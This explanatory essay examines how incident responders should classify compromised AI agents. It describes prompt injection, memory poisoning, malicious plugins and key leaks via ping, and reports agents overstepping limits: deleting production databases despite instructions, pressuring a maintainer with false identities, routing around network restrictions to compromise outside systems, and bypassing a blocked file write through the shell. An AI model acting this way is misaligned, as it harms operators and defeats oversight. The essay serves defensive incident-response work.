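# How incident response should classify and handle compromised AI agents

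## What incident responders do, and what it means for an agent to be compromised

Incident response is the work an organisation does when its computer security fails. Responders find out what happened, stop the damage, remove the cause, restore service and tell the people who need to know. In the past few years, this work has come to include AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web or send email. An agent is compromised when someone other than its operator or user is steering its actions. When an organisation discovers a compromised agent, its responders have to decide what sort of incident they have, and the existing categories, which were developed for stolen passwords and infected machines, fit only in part.

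### Events and incidents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) for most organisations, of any sector or size. The guide defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt, an update installing or an application answering a request. Computers produce events constantly, and most are harmless. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power cut counts. Incidents are a narrower category, and telling whether one has occurred often takes some analysis.

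The guide takes its definition of "incident" from federal law, where Congress added it in 2014. Under section 3552(b)(2) of title 44, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions. Condition (A) is that it endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or is about to do so. The danger can be to integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means protection against improper change or destruction, confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on access and disclosure, and availability means timely and reliable access. Condition (B) is that it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

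Both limbs matter for agents. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a stranger. Its account had permission to read the list and send email, so no one bypassed an access control. If the stranger induced the agent to send the list, limb (A) fits well enough, because the stranger had no authority over that data. If the agent got the address wrong, "without lawful authority" is harder to apply, but limb (B) still covers the case, provided the organisation has a policy against sending customer lists to outsiders. Either way there is an incident to respond to, but the statute does not help classify it.

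### The work, stage by stage

NIST's 2012 guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare then, and responders usually finished with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues point out that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and their edition of the guide replaces the cycle with six functions from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back throughout the process instead of only at the end. The new edition lets organisations use whichever model suits them, and the work involved is much the same.

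Suppose a thief tricks a payroll clerk into giving up a password. Preparation is the work the organisation did beforehand: keeping logs and tested backups, deciding who has the authority to shut down a system, and writing playbooks, which set out the response steps for one kind of incident. Detection starts when monitoring picks up a login from an unlikely place and ends when an analyst compares the facts with the organisation's criteria and declares an incident. Containment stops further harm before anyone removes the cause, in this case by locking the clerk's account.

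Eradication removes the cause of the compromise and anything it left behind. For example, the thief may have set up a rule that forwards the clerk's mail, which would keep working after the password was changed. Responders use the term "persistence" for anything left behind that lets a compromise survive a restart or a new session. Recovery restores normal service, from clean backups if necessary, and responders check the restored systems before people rely on them. Reporting continues throughout the response and includes coordination among everyone involved, formal notice to regulators and affected people, public statements, and voluntary sharing of threat information with other organisations.

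Recent guidance for AI keeps nearly the same sequence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups ten voluntary practices under Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. (The NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

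Practitioners differ on how well the sequence suits agents. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* collects the abstracts from its May 2026 workshop on the subject. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described the same planning cycle applied to new assets, new colleagues and new ways of failing. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applies, but identified a specific weakness in each phase. James Perry, head of incident response at CrowdStrike, stressed that traditional methods predate AI infrastructure, which is short-lived and often keeps no logs. Saul's description of the work as "not a new discipline" is more telling because all three companies sell security products or services and so have some interest in the problem looking large.

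NIST took an intermediate position. In November it published a report on the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report and plans to update the general response guide. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Until the update appears, responders are relying on the 2025 guide and their own judgement.

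### Why the label comes early

Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders first check that a reported incident is real and estimate how bad it is, then look more closely and assign it a type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service. The type determines which playbook responders use, because organisations write playbooks for the kinds of incident they expect most. Responders also use the type to decide which records to save first and whom to contact, such as human resources for a malicious insider, a cloud provider for a break-in on its servers, or lawyers if a prosecution looks likely.

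It can also start a reporting deadline. US federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, while CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* make reporting voluntary for everyone else. Whether other notification laws apply depends on an organisation's sector and on where it and its customers are.

Responders who mislabel an incident waste effort on the wrong response. Against ransomware, they disconnect the infected machine and turn to the backups, but in an account takeover, disconnecting the account owner's laptop achieves nothing because the thief is logging in from somewhere else. Responders can make a similar mistake with agents. Participants in the NIST workshop observed that isolating a single host may not stop an agent with access to several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

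### The parts of an agent

An agent's components help explain why isolating one machine might fail. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used agent products in *Ring-0 by Default* and found much the same components in each.

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| Model | The language model. It takes in text and produces text; on its own it keeps no state and cannot act on a computer. |
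| Harness | The software around the model, which feeds it input, executes its tool calls and keeps its state. |
| Tools | The operations the harness offers, such as reading a file or sending an email. A tool call is the model's request to use one. |
| Tool servers | Separate programs that supply further tools, commonly through a standard named the Model Context Protocol. |
| Skills | Installable packages, often from third parties, that give the agent a new ability. |
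| Memory files | Notes that the agent writes in one session and loads in later ones. |
| Transcript | The harness's own saved record of a session, which it can reload to resume work. |
| Credentials | The passwords, tokens and keys that let the agent into other systems. The account, token or key under which it acts there is its agent identity. |
| Host | The computer, virtual machine or container on which the harness runs. |

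Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test is failing. The harness sends the model that request, along with standing instructions and the contents of the memory files. The model responds with a tool call to run the test. The harness runs it on the host, records the output and sends it back to the model. The model then makes another call to open a file, and the loop continues until it produces an answer instead of a tool call. The model can act only through the harness, with whatever permissions the harness has.

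Those permissions are often broad. By default, Li and colleagues write, a coding agent acts with the full authority of the user who started it, though approval prompts and sandboxes (confined environments) can narrow that authority from outside. This is part of why they compare agents to operating systems. They surveyed the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT. All five had the loop, the tools, installable skills and a memory that outlasts the session. Four had tool servers as a standard feature, and three could fully resume a saved session. The survey recorded whether each feature was present but not whether anything protected it.

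An agent's reach is all the systems and data it can access with its tools and credentials. A chatbot without tools has almost no reach, and the worst it can do is mislead its reader. A coding agent on a laptop may hold tokens for the company's code repository and cloud account, which extend its reach far beyond the laptop. Larger systems can also contain several sub-agents and additional software to coordinate them.

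### Who chooses the next step

In a fixed-workflow agent, program code sets the order of steps, while in an open-ended agent the model chooses each next step at run time. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) makes this distinction and classifies most existing applications as fixed-workflow, with open-ended agents such as OpenClaw appearing only recently. One of its fixed-workflow examples is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that plans research questions, collects web pages and stored documents, and writes up the result.

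This difference affects which actions a responder can rule out. If an agent follows a fixed workflow, a responder who can read its code can list, at least roughly, what it could have done during the incident. If an agent is open-ended and has a command line, the only safe assumption is that it could have done anything its access allowed. Many products presumably fall between the two, with a fixed sequence that includes one or two steps where the model chooses what to do.

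### How somebody else takes over

Attackers usually compromise an agent through something it reads. The operator's instructions, the user's request, tool outputs and file contents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should obey from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this with text, often hidden in a file, web page or tool result, that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

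An outsider can steer an agent without stealing a password or running malicious code. In a harmless example, a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe, and the page contains white text on a white background asking AI readers to finish with a fact about penguins. The agent does so, which means the recipe site's owner has steered someone else's agent for one sentence.

Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's stored notes or knowledge base so that it steers later sessions. For example, the recipe page could instead have induced the agent to save a note that its user likes answers in rhyme. On Thursday, in a new session about tax, the agent would then answer in rhyme. Closing the first session would not prevent this, because the note would already be in the memory file, and the records of Thursday's session would not include the recipe page.

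Cai and colleagues describe this as two phases that occur in separate runs, one that writes the bad data and one that retrieves it. Sometimes only the retrieval is visible, because the attacker edited a stored document without involving the agent. Cai and colleagues call prompt injection and memory poisoning the most prevalent of ten threats to agent applications listed by OWASP, a group that catalogues software security risks. The list also includes older threats, such as tampered components from suppliers and flaws that let an outsider run code.

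### Three conditions that look alike

Suppose a company's agent deletes a folder of customer records. An attacker may have planted an instruction in a support ticket that the agent read. The agent may have malfunctioned and confused two folders with similar names. Or it may have departed from its mandate: it was told to free up disk space and leave customer records alone, but deleted them because that was the quickest way to finish. In all three cases the same account issues the same command, and the file server's log is identical. The remedies are quite different because only the first case involves planted text to find and an attacker who may try again.

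Cai and colleagues work through a milder case, in which a user of GPT-Researcher complains that one research summary contains false information, though other tasks came out fine. The analyst starts with three possible causes: the model hallucinated, someone altered a web page that the program read, or someone poisoned its knowledge base. The first is a malfunction and the other two are attacks, but the user sees the same faulty summary in each case. The program's log, which included its research plan and links to the pages it had read, was enough for the analyst to rule out the model and the web pages. That left the knowledge base as the suspected cause, but the log didn't show which document was at fault.

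An agent can also do what an intruder would do without any intruder involved, at least in tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts that one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do, so the results don't show how often ordinary products misbehave.

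Official sources have not settled on how to classify such cases. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories on NIST's behalf. One covered attacks on AI, including prompt injection. The other covered misuse and malfunction, including hallucination and reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Five months later, NIST and its partner agencies introduced the term "control incident" for departures from intended behavior that nobody directed. Actions that someone did direct are attacks, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions resulting from a prompt injection count as instructed. A responder who finds an empty folder seldom knows yet whether anyone directed the action.

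### The question and four candidate answers

An organisation may have to classify a compromised agent before it knows the cause, and it can choose any of four labels. It can treat the agent as a misbehaving application, with a fault that its developers need to find and correct. It can treat the case as an operating-system intrusion, on the grounds that whoever steers the agent can run commands on the host. It can treat the case as a compromised identity, in which an outsider uses the agent's trusted account to do what the outsider could not do directly. TechInformed, reporting on government guidance, calls this a "confused deputy". Or it can treat the case as a control incident, in which the agent itself exceeded its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to.

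## The case for treating it as a misbehaving application

In many agent incidents, the agent does harm using credentials its operator issued and interfaces it had permission to use, without anyone breaking in. In these cases the organisation has a piece of faulty software, which it already employs people to fix. They can narrow a permission or correct the code, then test and release the change. On this view, calling in intrusion specialists mostly wastes time.

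### Incidents without an intruder

Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) makes this argument most fully. Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, holds that most agent incidents never involve an intruder. It attributes them to overly broad permissions, ambiguous instructions, retrieved documents that redirected the agent, and model providers that changed a model's behaviour after the customer had validated it.

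If Kovrr is right, several stages of the response change. Eradication "has no object" because there is no malware to remove, so responders instead correct the permissions, the prompt or the model version. Hunting for known signs of an attacker turns up nothing. Recovery mainly means reversing what the agent wrote. Kovrr complains that a threat-hunting team will spend its first hours looking for an attacker who doesn't exist, when the agent's owner could have found the bad setting. Security staff would still help to work out what the agent had accessed or changed.

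One of Kovrr's causes, a retrieved document that redirects the agent, differs from the rest because it can involve an attacker. The document may redirect the agent by accident, for example if it describes an outdated procedure. But if someone wrote it to redirect the agent, that is prompt injection. Valid credentials are evidence that nobody broke in, but investigators can learn very little from them about who was directing the agent.

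Testers at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, demonstrated this on an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, they persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting service on the company's approved list. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to that repository, using only permissions it legitimately had.

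### How often there is no attacker

Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave the best-known figure at a conference in June 2026. He said that internal violations of company policy, rather than malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. "There may be no attacker here," Porter said, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

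The forecast was over a year old by then. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* reproduces it from a Gartner guide of February 2025, where it applied "through 2026". Neither Porter's reported remarks nor the extract gives any data behind the 80%. The extract mentions research involving 318 senior executives but doesn't connect it to the forecast. Gartner sells advice on managing these risks, and security vendors use the guide as marketing. For example, Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* offers free copies and notes that Gartner names Monitaur in the guide.

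Even if the number is right, responders can't read it as the odds that no attacker is behind the agent they are investigating. It covers all corporate use of AI, so an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot presumably counts. It also counts transactions, and one runaway agent can produce thousands of them. Porter included prompt injection among the causes of AI incidents, and attackers play a larger part in other Gartner figures. In a survey by Gartner (2025), 32% of organisations reported a prompt-based attack on their AI applications in the previous 12 months. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) describes an earlier Gartner forecast that outsiders and malicious insiders will abuse AI agents in a quarter of enterprise breaches by 2028.

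Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started from 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those (55%), an AI system damaged a company's production systems with no attacker involved. In one case, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, deleted the company's production database and then its backups within seconds while doing a routine task.

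The count has weaknesses. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company, and they acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic public failures. Attacks are probably underrepresented, because a successful prompt injection is more likely to go unnoticed than a deleted database. Their three categories of harm also add up to 218 incidents, not 188, without explanation. Still, 188 documented cases are enough to establish that accidents are common.

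A second argument for this position applies even when there is an attacker. When someone exploits a weakness in a web application, companies have always treated it as a bug for developers to fix. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that security leaders tended to worry about exotic threats while the real vulnerabilities came from basic implementation mistakes. One client feared that its model would be stolen, but its application called an outside provider's model, so there was nothing to steal. Elsewhere, developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser history, where anyone with access to the user's machine could take or alter them. A product team is the right group to fix that. Gartner (2026) similarly predicts that incidents involving custom-built AI applications will take up half of all response effort by 2028, and partly blames companies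 that deploy these tools before fully testing them.

### The application playbook

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) locates these incidents in the application itself. When someone persuades a customer-service chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the network carries an ordinary request and reply. A product team would handle the problem much like any other serious bug.

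| Step | What the team does | When the step works |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Assigns the problem to whoever owns the agent and its permissions | The agent has a known owner, who would recognise signs of an attack |
| End the session | Stops the run, or switches off the affected feature | The harm stops when the run stops |
| Reproduce the fault | Gives the agent the same input and watches what it does | The input still exists and the agent responds to it consistently |
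| Change the prompt, filter or permission | Removes what seems to have caused the behaviour | The cause is something the team controls |
| Test | Repeats the failed case, along with a standing set of normal and hostile ones | The tests resemble what the agent will meet in use |
| Redeploy | Releases the new version and closes the ticket | The new version inherits nothing harmful from the old one |

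The product team can often act more precisely than a security team could. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that organisations be able to revoke an agent's access to a single connected service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. Customers can then keep using the assistant, even if it can no longer look up orders, for example.

Restricting an agent's permissions is a stronger fix than adding a line to its prompt, because other software enforces the restriction whatever the model produces. A prompt instruction works only if the model follows it, and Halamish and Tokarev report that the PocketOS agent overrode explicit safety instructions. They recommend requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action, and they estimate that this control alone would have prevented most of the 65 cases in which agents deleted data or code.

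Testing an agent takes more care than testing conventional software. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a change to the prompt, the filters or the model can alter behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. For example, a support agent told never to discuss other customers' orders might start refusing to discuss the caller's own. The team therefore has to re-run all its tests, not just the case that failed.

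Redeploying the agent also doesn't repair the damage already done. Kovrr suggests that organisations list in advance which of an agent's actions they can undo. They can usually restore a database row and may be able to recall a payment for a limited time, but they can't unsend an email.

### A runaway accounting agent

Mandiant investigated a case that fits this playbook almost perfectly. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program) in under an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions, Help Net Security reports.

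Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, citing Mandiant's report. A global financial services company used the agent to reconcile anomalies in a ledger and had given it permission to read and change billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking for help.

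Each step of the playbook applies here. The ticket goes to the team that runs the accounting agent, and ending the session stops the spending. The developers can put the corrupted record into a test copy of the ledger and see whether the loop returns. They can then make a failed tool call end the task and alert a person, limit how many calls the agent may make, and withdraw its permission to change the billing databases. They test the new version on the same record before releasing it. Someone still has to repair the disrupted transactions, but the company doesn't need to search its computers for malware.

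Churchill, whose company runs a fleet of agents, stresses that the limit must apply before each call, because a spending report arrives too late. The agent averaged about four calls a second at a little over $3 each, so a cap of 200 calls would have stopped it in less than a minute, after it had spent less than $700.

However, no one could have told from the bill alone that this was an accident. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. A finance department would have seen much the same sudden spike. In some intrusions of this kind, the thieves also created hidden accounts to keep their access and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. A spending cap on the company's own agent would not have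 removed those accounts.

Responders can separate these two cases by checking whether the calls came from the company's agent or from someone else using its key. But an attacker can also make the company's own agent issue excessive calls. The security company Forcepoint simulated this with a research agent that read a poisoned source, which kept supplying related topics to investigate. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, the agent made 500 tool calls, the maximum the demonstration allowed. With a call budget and an automatic cut-off, it made one. Forcepoint had not seen this attack outside its simulation. The same cap would limit the damage whether the cause was a poisoned source or a corrupted null, so the application fix is worth making before responders have examined what the agent read to find the cause.

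That person may not be involved yet. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* cites Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh, who observes that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

### The same steps on a hijacked agent

Suppose a customer-support agent sends order histories to an outside address because someone planted an instruction in a support ticket. The product team ends the session and tries to reproduce the fault. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct events from the logs.

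If the planted text works one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, a developer who tries to reproduce the fault five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer could then easily close the ticket as a passing glitch. A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once would require 29 attempts. For the same reason, five clean runs after a fix are weak evidence that it worked.

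A filter may not help for long either. If the team blocks the wording it found in the ticket, the attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless other ways.

The fix can also leave the attacker's instructions in place. In one assessment from Mandiant's March edition, testers exploited a permissions flaw to save a malicious prompt in another user's profile. The AI agent then emailed that user's private data to the testers every time they logged in. Fixing the flaw would have stopped anyone from saving another prompt this way, but the existing one would have kept working until someone deleted it.

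The most serious weakness is that a bug report directs attention to where someone noticed the bug. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. After the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, the attacker stole access tokens and released a worm into about 100 of the company's code repositories, where it collected passwords and source code. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, and another employee installed it.

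A product team could have written this up as "assistant recommends unsafe package" and made the assistant check packages against an approved list, a control Mandiant recommends. But by then the worm was in repositories that might not appear in the original session's record. An ordinary bug report doesn't prompt anyone to ask what was reachable from the compromised session. Meghnagi and colleagues would have responders ask this, including which documents the agent could retrieve, which tools it could use and which other systems trusted its output.

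Filing an incident as a ticket can also keep it from people who ought to know about it. According to a vendor's comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, OpenAI at first classed an incident involving its agents as a misaligned model rather than a security incident, which is why it became known only when researchers published their findings.

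### Which agents it suits

The application label fits an agent best when the agent follows a fixed workflow, has no command line and keeps no lasting memory. A fixed workflow limits what the agent could have done. An agent without a command line cannot easily install a program that keeps running after the session ends, and if it also has no lasting memory, the next session starts from the operator's settings. An agent needs all three properties for the label to fit well. GPT-Researcher, for example, follows a fixed workflow, but the analyst who investigated its false summary came to suspect the stored documents it drew on.

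If an agent can only read invoices and assign each one to a spending category, the worst it can do is assign the wrong category. A supplier who hides text in an invoice to cause that is an attacker, but the product team can still handle nearly all of the response. They would correct the affected records, change how the agent reads invoices and report the supplier.

The backup company Cohesity points out in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* that a coding error may leave an agent's identity trustworthy, while a stolen credential casts doubt on everything done under that identity. If the invoice agent's key has leaked, its narrow workflow offers no protection, because the thief can use the key without the agent.

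Much of the evidence for incidents without an attacker comes from quite different agents. Nearly half of the 137 cases of real-world damage that Halamish and Tokarev counted were deletions, and in almost all of those a coding agent had access to a command line or a code repository and needed no confirmation before running destructive commands. An accident may well be the most likely explanation with such an agent, but mistaking an attack for an accident would also leave the most of the attacker's work in place. A product team that wants to keep responsibility for the incident should be able to identify the ordinary instruction or bad record that triggered the agent's behavior, as the accounting agent's developers could with their corrupted null.

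## The case for treating it as an operating-system intrusion

If an outsider could run commands on a laptop, intrusion responders start by assuming the outsider may have used everything the account could reach, and they narrow the scope only as evidence comes in. A coding agent with a command line gives the same kind of access to whoever directs it. On this view, the team should handle a hijacked agent like any attacker who can run commands on the operating system.

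### Two kinds of break-in

"Operating-system intrusion" can mean two things here, and they lead to different investigations. In a host intrusion, an attacker controls processes running under one of the host's accounts. The term can also mean an agent intrusion, where the attacker controls the agent itself. This usage treats the agent as a kind of operating system, with its own programs, storage and start-up files.

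Suppose a coding agent reads a project file that contains a planted instruction. If the instruction makes the agent set up a scheduled job on the laptop, that is a host intrusion, and an ordinary security sensor can detect it. The instruction could instead make the agent save a line to its memory file. This leaves almost no sign of an intrusion on the laptop, where text files change all day, but the agent will load that line at the start of its next session. Responders who wipe the laptop and then restore the developer's project folder may put the line back.

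Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, make the most direct case for examining the host. They argue that people often misdiagnose old operating-system problems as new attacks on the model. Their examples include file paths that lead out of the permitted folder, permitted programs that start forbidden ones, exposed credentials, and build scripts that run again later. These problems occur below the level of the tool call. An agent's record may show a single request to run the tests, while the operating system opens hundreds of files and starts several programs.

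Hegelich and colleagues also point out that an attacker who steers an agent can use programs already on the machine, such as the command shell and the download tool curl. Security teams call this "living off the land". It weakens Kovrr's argument that there is nothing to eradicate when there is no malware, because intruders who work this way don't need malware. Four of the paper's seven authors work for one company, Evercursion, and the paper presents protective software that works at the operating-system level, so its account of the problem favors its own solution.

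They also describe the theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Attackers replaced a developer's copy of pyenv, a tool for managing Python versions, with a malicious one. The attackers then compromised two more engineers through an internal AI tool, took a deployment token and reached the service that signs transfers. A team would have missed the other two engineers if it had examined only the first developer's laptop, or the way the attackers got in if it had examined only the AI tool.

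Some attacks don't involve the model. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw and two related platforms. These agents can load plugins, which are ordinary program code running inside the agent's main process. Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on the two platforms that would load them, with all five models. The attack never worked on the third platform, SeClaw, which does not load plugins bundled with skills. Running a malicious plugin is a host intrusion in the strict sense because the attacker's code runs directly, and a log of the model's tool calls may contain no sign of it.

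### The agent measured against a textbook

Li and colleagues make the case for agent intrusion. For security purposes, they say, an agent is an operating system if it meets three criteria:

- **Resource multiplexing.** The agent shares the host's processes, files, network connections and memory among activities that run at the same time, such as the main task, sub-agents and background jobs.
- **Mediated access.** Those activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, namely the tool call.
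- **Persistent state.** The agent keeps memory, configuration or schedules that outlast a session and shape later ones.

A chatbot meets none of these three conditions. A tool-using agent that keeps nothing between sessions has only mediated access, while a modern coding agent meets all three.

Li and colleagues then used standard operating-system textbooks to draw up a checklist of 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, from scheduling to file permissions. Starting from textbooks rather than known attacks let them record what agents lack, including gaps that nobody had tried to exploit yet. They treated the model and its context window (the text it can take in at once) as the processor and left both out of the comparison. For each mechanism, they searched product documentation, source code and research papers for a counterpart in agents and gave the mechanism a verdict.

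| Verdict | What it means | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | The agent has the mechanism in essentially the same form, so existing defences carry over. | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids. | A folder restriction in the file tool that a shell command avoids | 26 |
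| Missing | Li and colleagues found no counterpart. | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | The mechanism exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails. | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state | 14 |
| Novel | Operating systems have no equivalent. | Tokens, the units of text that models process, which also cost money | 9, all counted above |

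The five counts add up to 125 because "novel" is a second label on mechanisms that already have another verdict. The other four add up to 116.

The missing mechanisms are mostly protections. Nine of the 12 file mechanisms have no counterpart in agents, and neither do any of the six that measure and limit resource use. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven are plain functions and four are protections at the boundary between agent and host. These four include the sandbox and the hook, which is code that intercepts a tool call before it runs. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that operating-system designers assume a running program may be hostile, whereas agent designers assumed the model would cooperate.

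"Degraded" has been called the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected. In an incident, somebody will say that the agent couldn't write outside its project folder, but that restriction may apply only to the file tool.

### Prompt injection as hijacked control flow

The map also lets us describe prompt injection in operating-system terms. An operating system's scheduler decides which program runs next. It is trusted code with a fixed policy that nothing a program reads from a file can change. In an agent, the model does the scheduling, so anyone who can write part of its input can add work to the agent's queue.

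Li and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as control-flow hijacking, in which input that should only be data makes a program carry out steps the attacker chose. They likewise treat memory poisoning as tampering with a store that has no integrity protection, and a tool whose description contains hidden instructions as a malicious device driver.

Operating systems limit control-flow hijacking by marking each region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so that an attacker cannot write data into memory and then have the processor run it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google and several universities and companies, explains why this defence is hard to apply to AI agents. A model takes in instructions and data together, so there are no separate regions to mark. Agents also have good reason to follow some instructions they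 find, such as those in the documentation of a service they have to use. False data can also do damage even if the agent follows no planted instruction, for example by supplying the wrong account number for a payment.

The main text of Li and colleagues' paper contains no response procedure, so any guidance for responders has to be inferred from its idea. When someone hijacks a conventional program, investigators look for when the attacker took control and distrust everything the program did afterwards. The same approach should work for an agent. Suppose a support agent reads a planted ticket at 10:02 and emails out a customer list at 10:40. A team treating this as a bug would concentrate on the email, while a team treating it as an intrusion would want to account for the 38 minutes in between, when the agent may have done other things for the attacker that nobody has noticed yet.

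### What makes a boundary reliable

Every estimate of an incident's scope relies on boundaries. Responders leave a system out of the investigation because a boundary would have stopped the attacker from reaching it, so they need to know how reliable that boundary is.

Li and colleagues use a test from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three requirements for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a resource. It must be non-bypassable, so that every relevant attempt goes through it. It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it governs cannot alter it. It must also be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

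A rule in a prompt fails all three requirements, however it is worded. If an operator tells an agent to work only in the project folder, the model may not follow the rule, so the agent can bypass it. The model receives the rule in the same input as the files it is supposed to govern, so text in one of those files can override it. Nor can anyone verify the rule, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspection.

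By the same test, Li and colleagues judge that a sandbox on the host that encloses the whole agent fully meets every requirement. In their assessment, hooks meet the first two requirements and partly meet the requirement of verifiability. Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above other text partly meets the requirement of being hard to bypass and meets none of the others.

Responders could apply the test to what people tell them during an incident. If the operator says the agent could never have reached the payroll system, responders should ask what would have prevented it. A firewall rule is a reason to leave payroll until later, but a sentence in the prompt is not.

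Checks outside the model can work and still leave gaps that an agent can use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, in which the company had switched off some of the model's safeguards. A network restriction stopped the agents from connecting to the internet directly, but it did not cover what a shared service for fetching software packages would do on their behalf. The agents, which no outsider was directing, used that service to send requests elsewhere and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate. They went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

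The same paper describes a smaller failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction planted in a code file caused Claude Code to leak the developer's keys through ping.

### Testing where the boundaries are

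Documentation often doesn't show whether a limit is enforced by program code or is only an instruction in a prompt. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms.

Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The researchers gave the agent its task on the command line, with nobody watching, and afterwards examined the processes, the files and the saved session. They judged every result by the state of the container because the agent's own tools could give false reports. One tool reported a deletion that the product had blocked. They tested each product's permission modes separately, from the default up to "bypass", the most permissive.

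Most experiments used scripted runs, real-model runs, or both. In a scripted run, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's choices. In a real-model run, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each test five times. Five results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so Li and colleagues report only that they saw no exceptions.

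One experiment tested whether an agent's tools could write a harmless marker file outside its workspace. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, while Claude Code's and Codex CLI's allowed it. A shell command then wrote the file in all three products. In the real-model runs, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell all five times, four of them after its file tool had blocked the write. The agent was finishing its task with a second tool that worked, and nobody had planted an instruction to get around the block.

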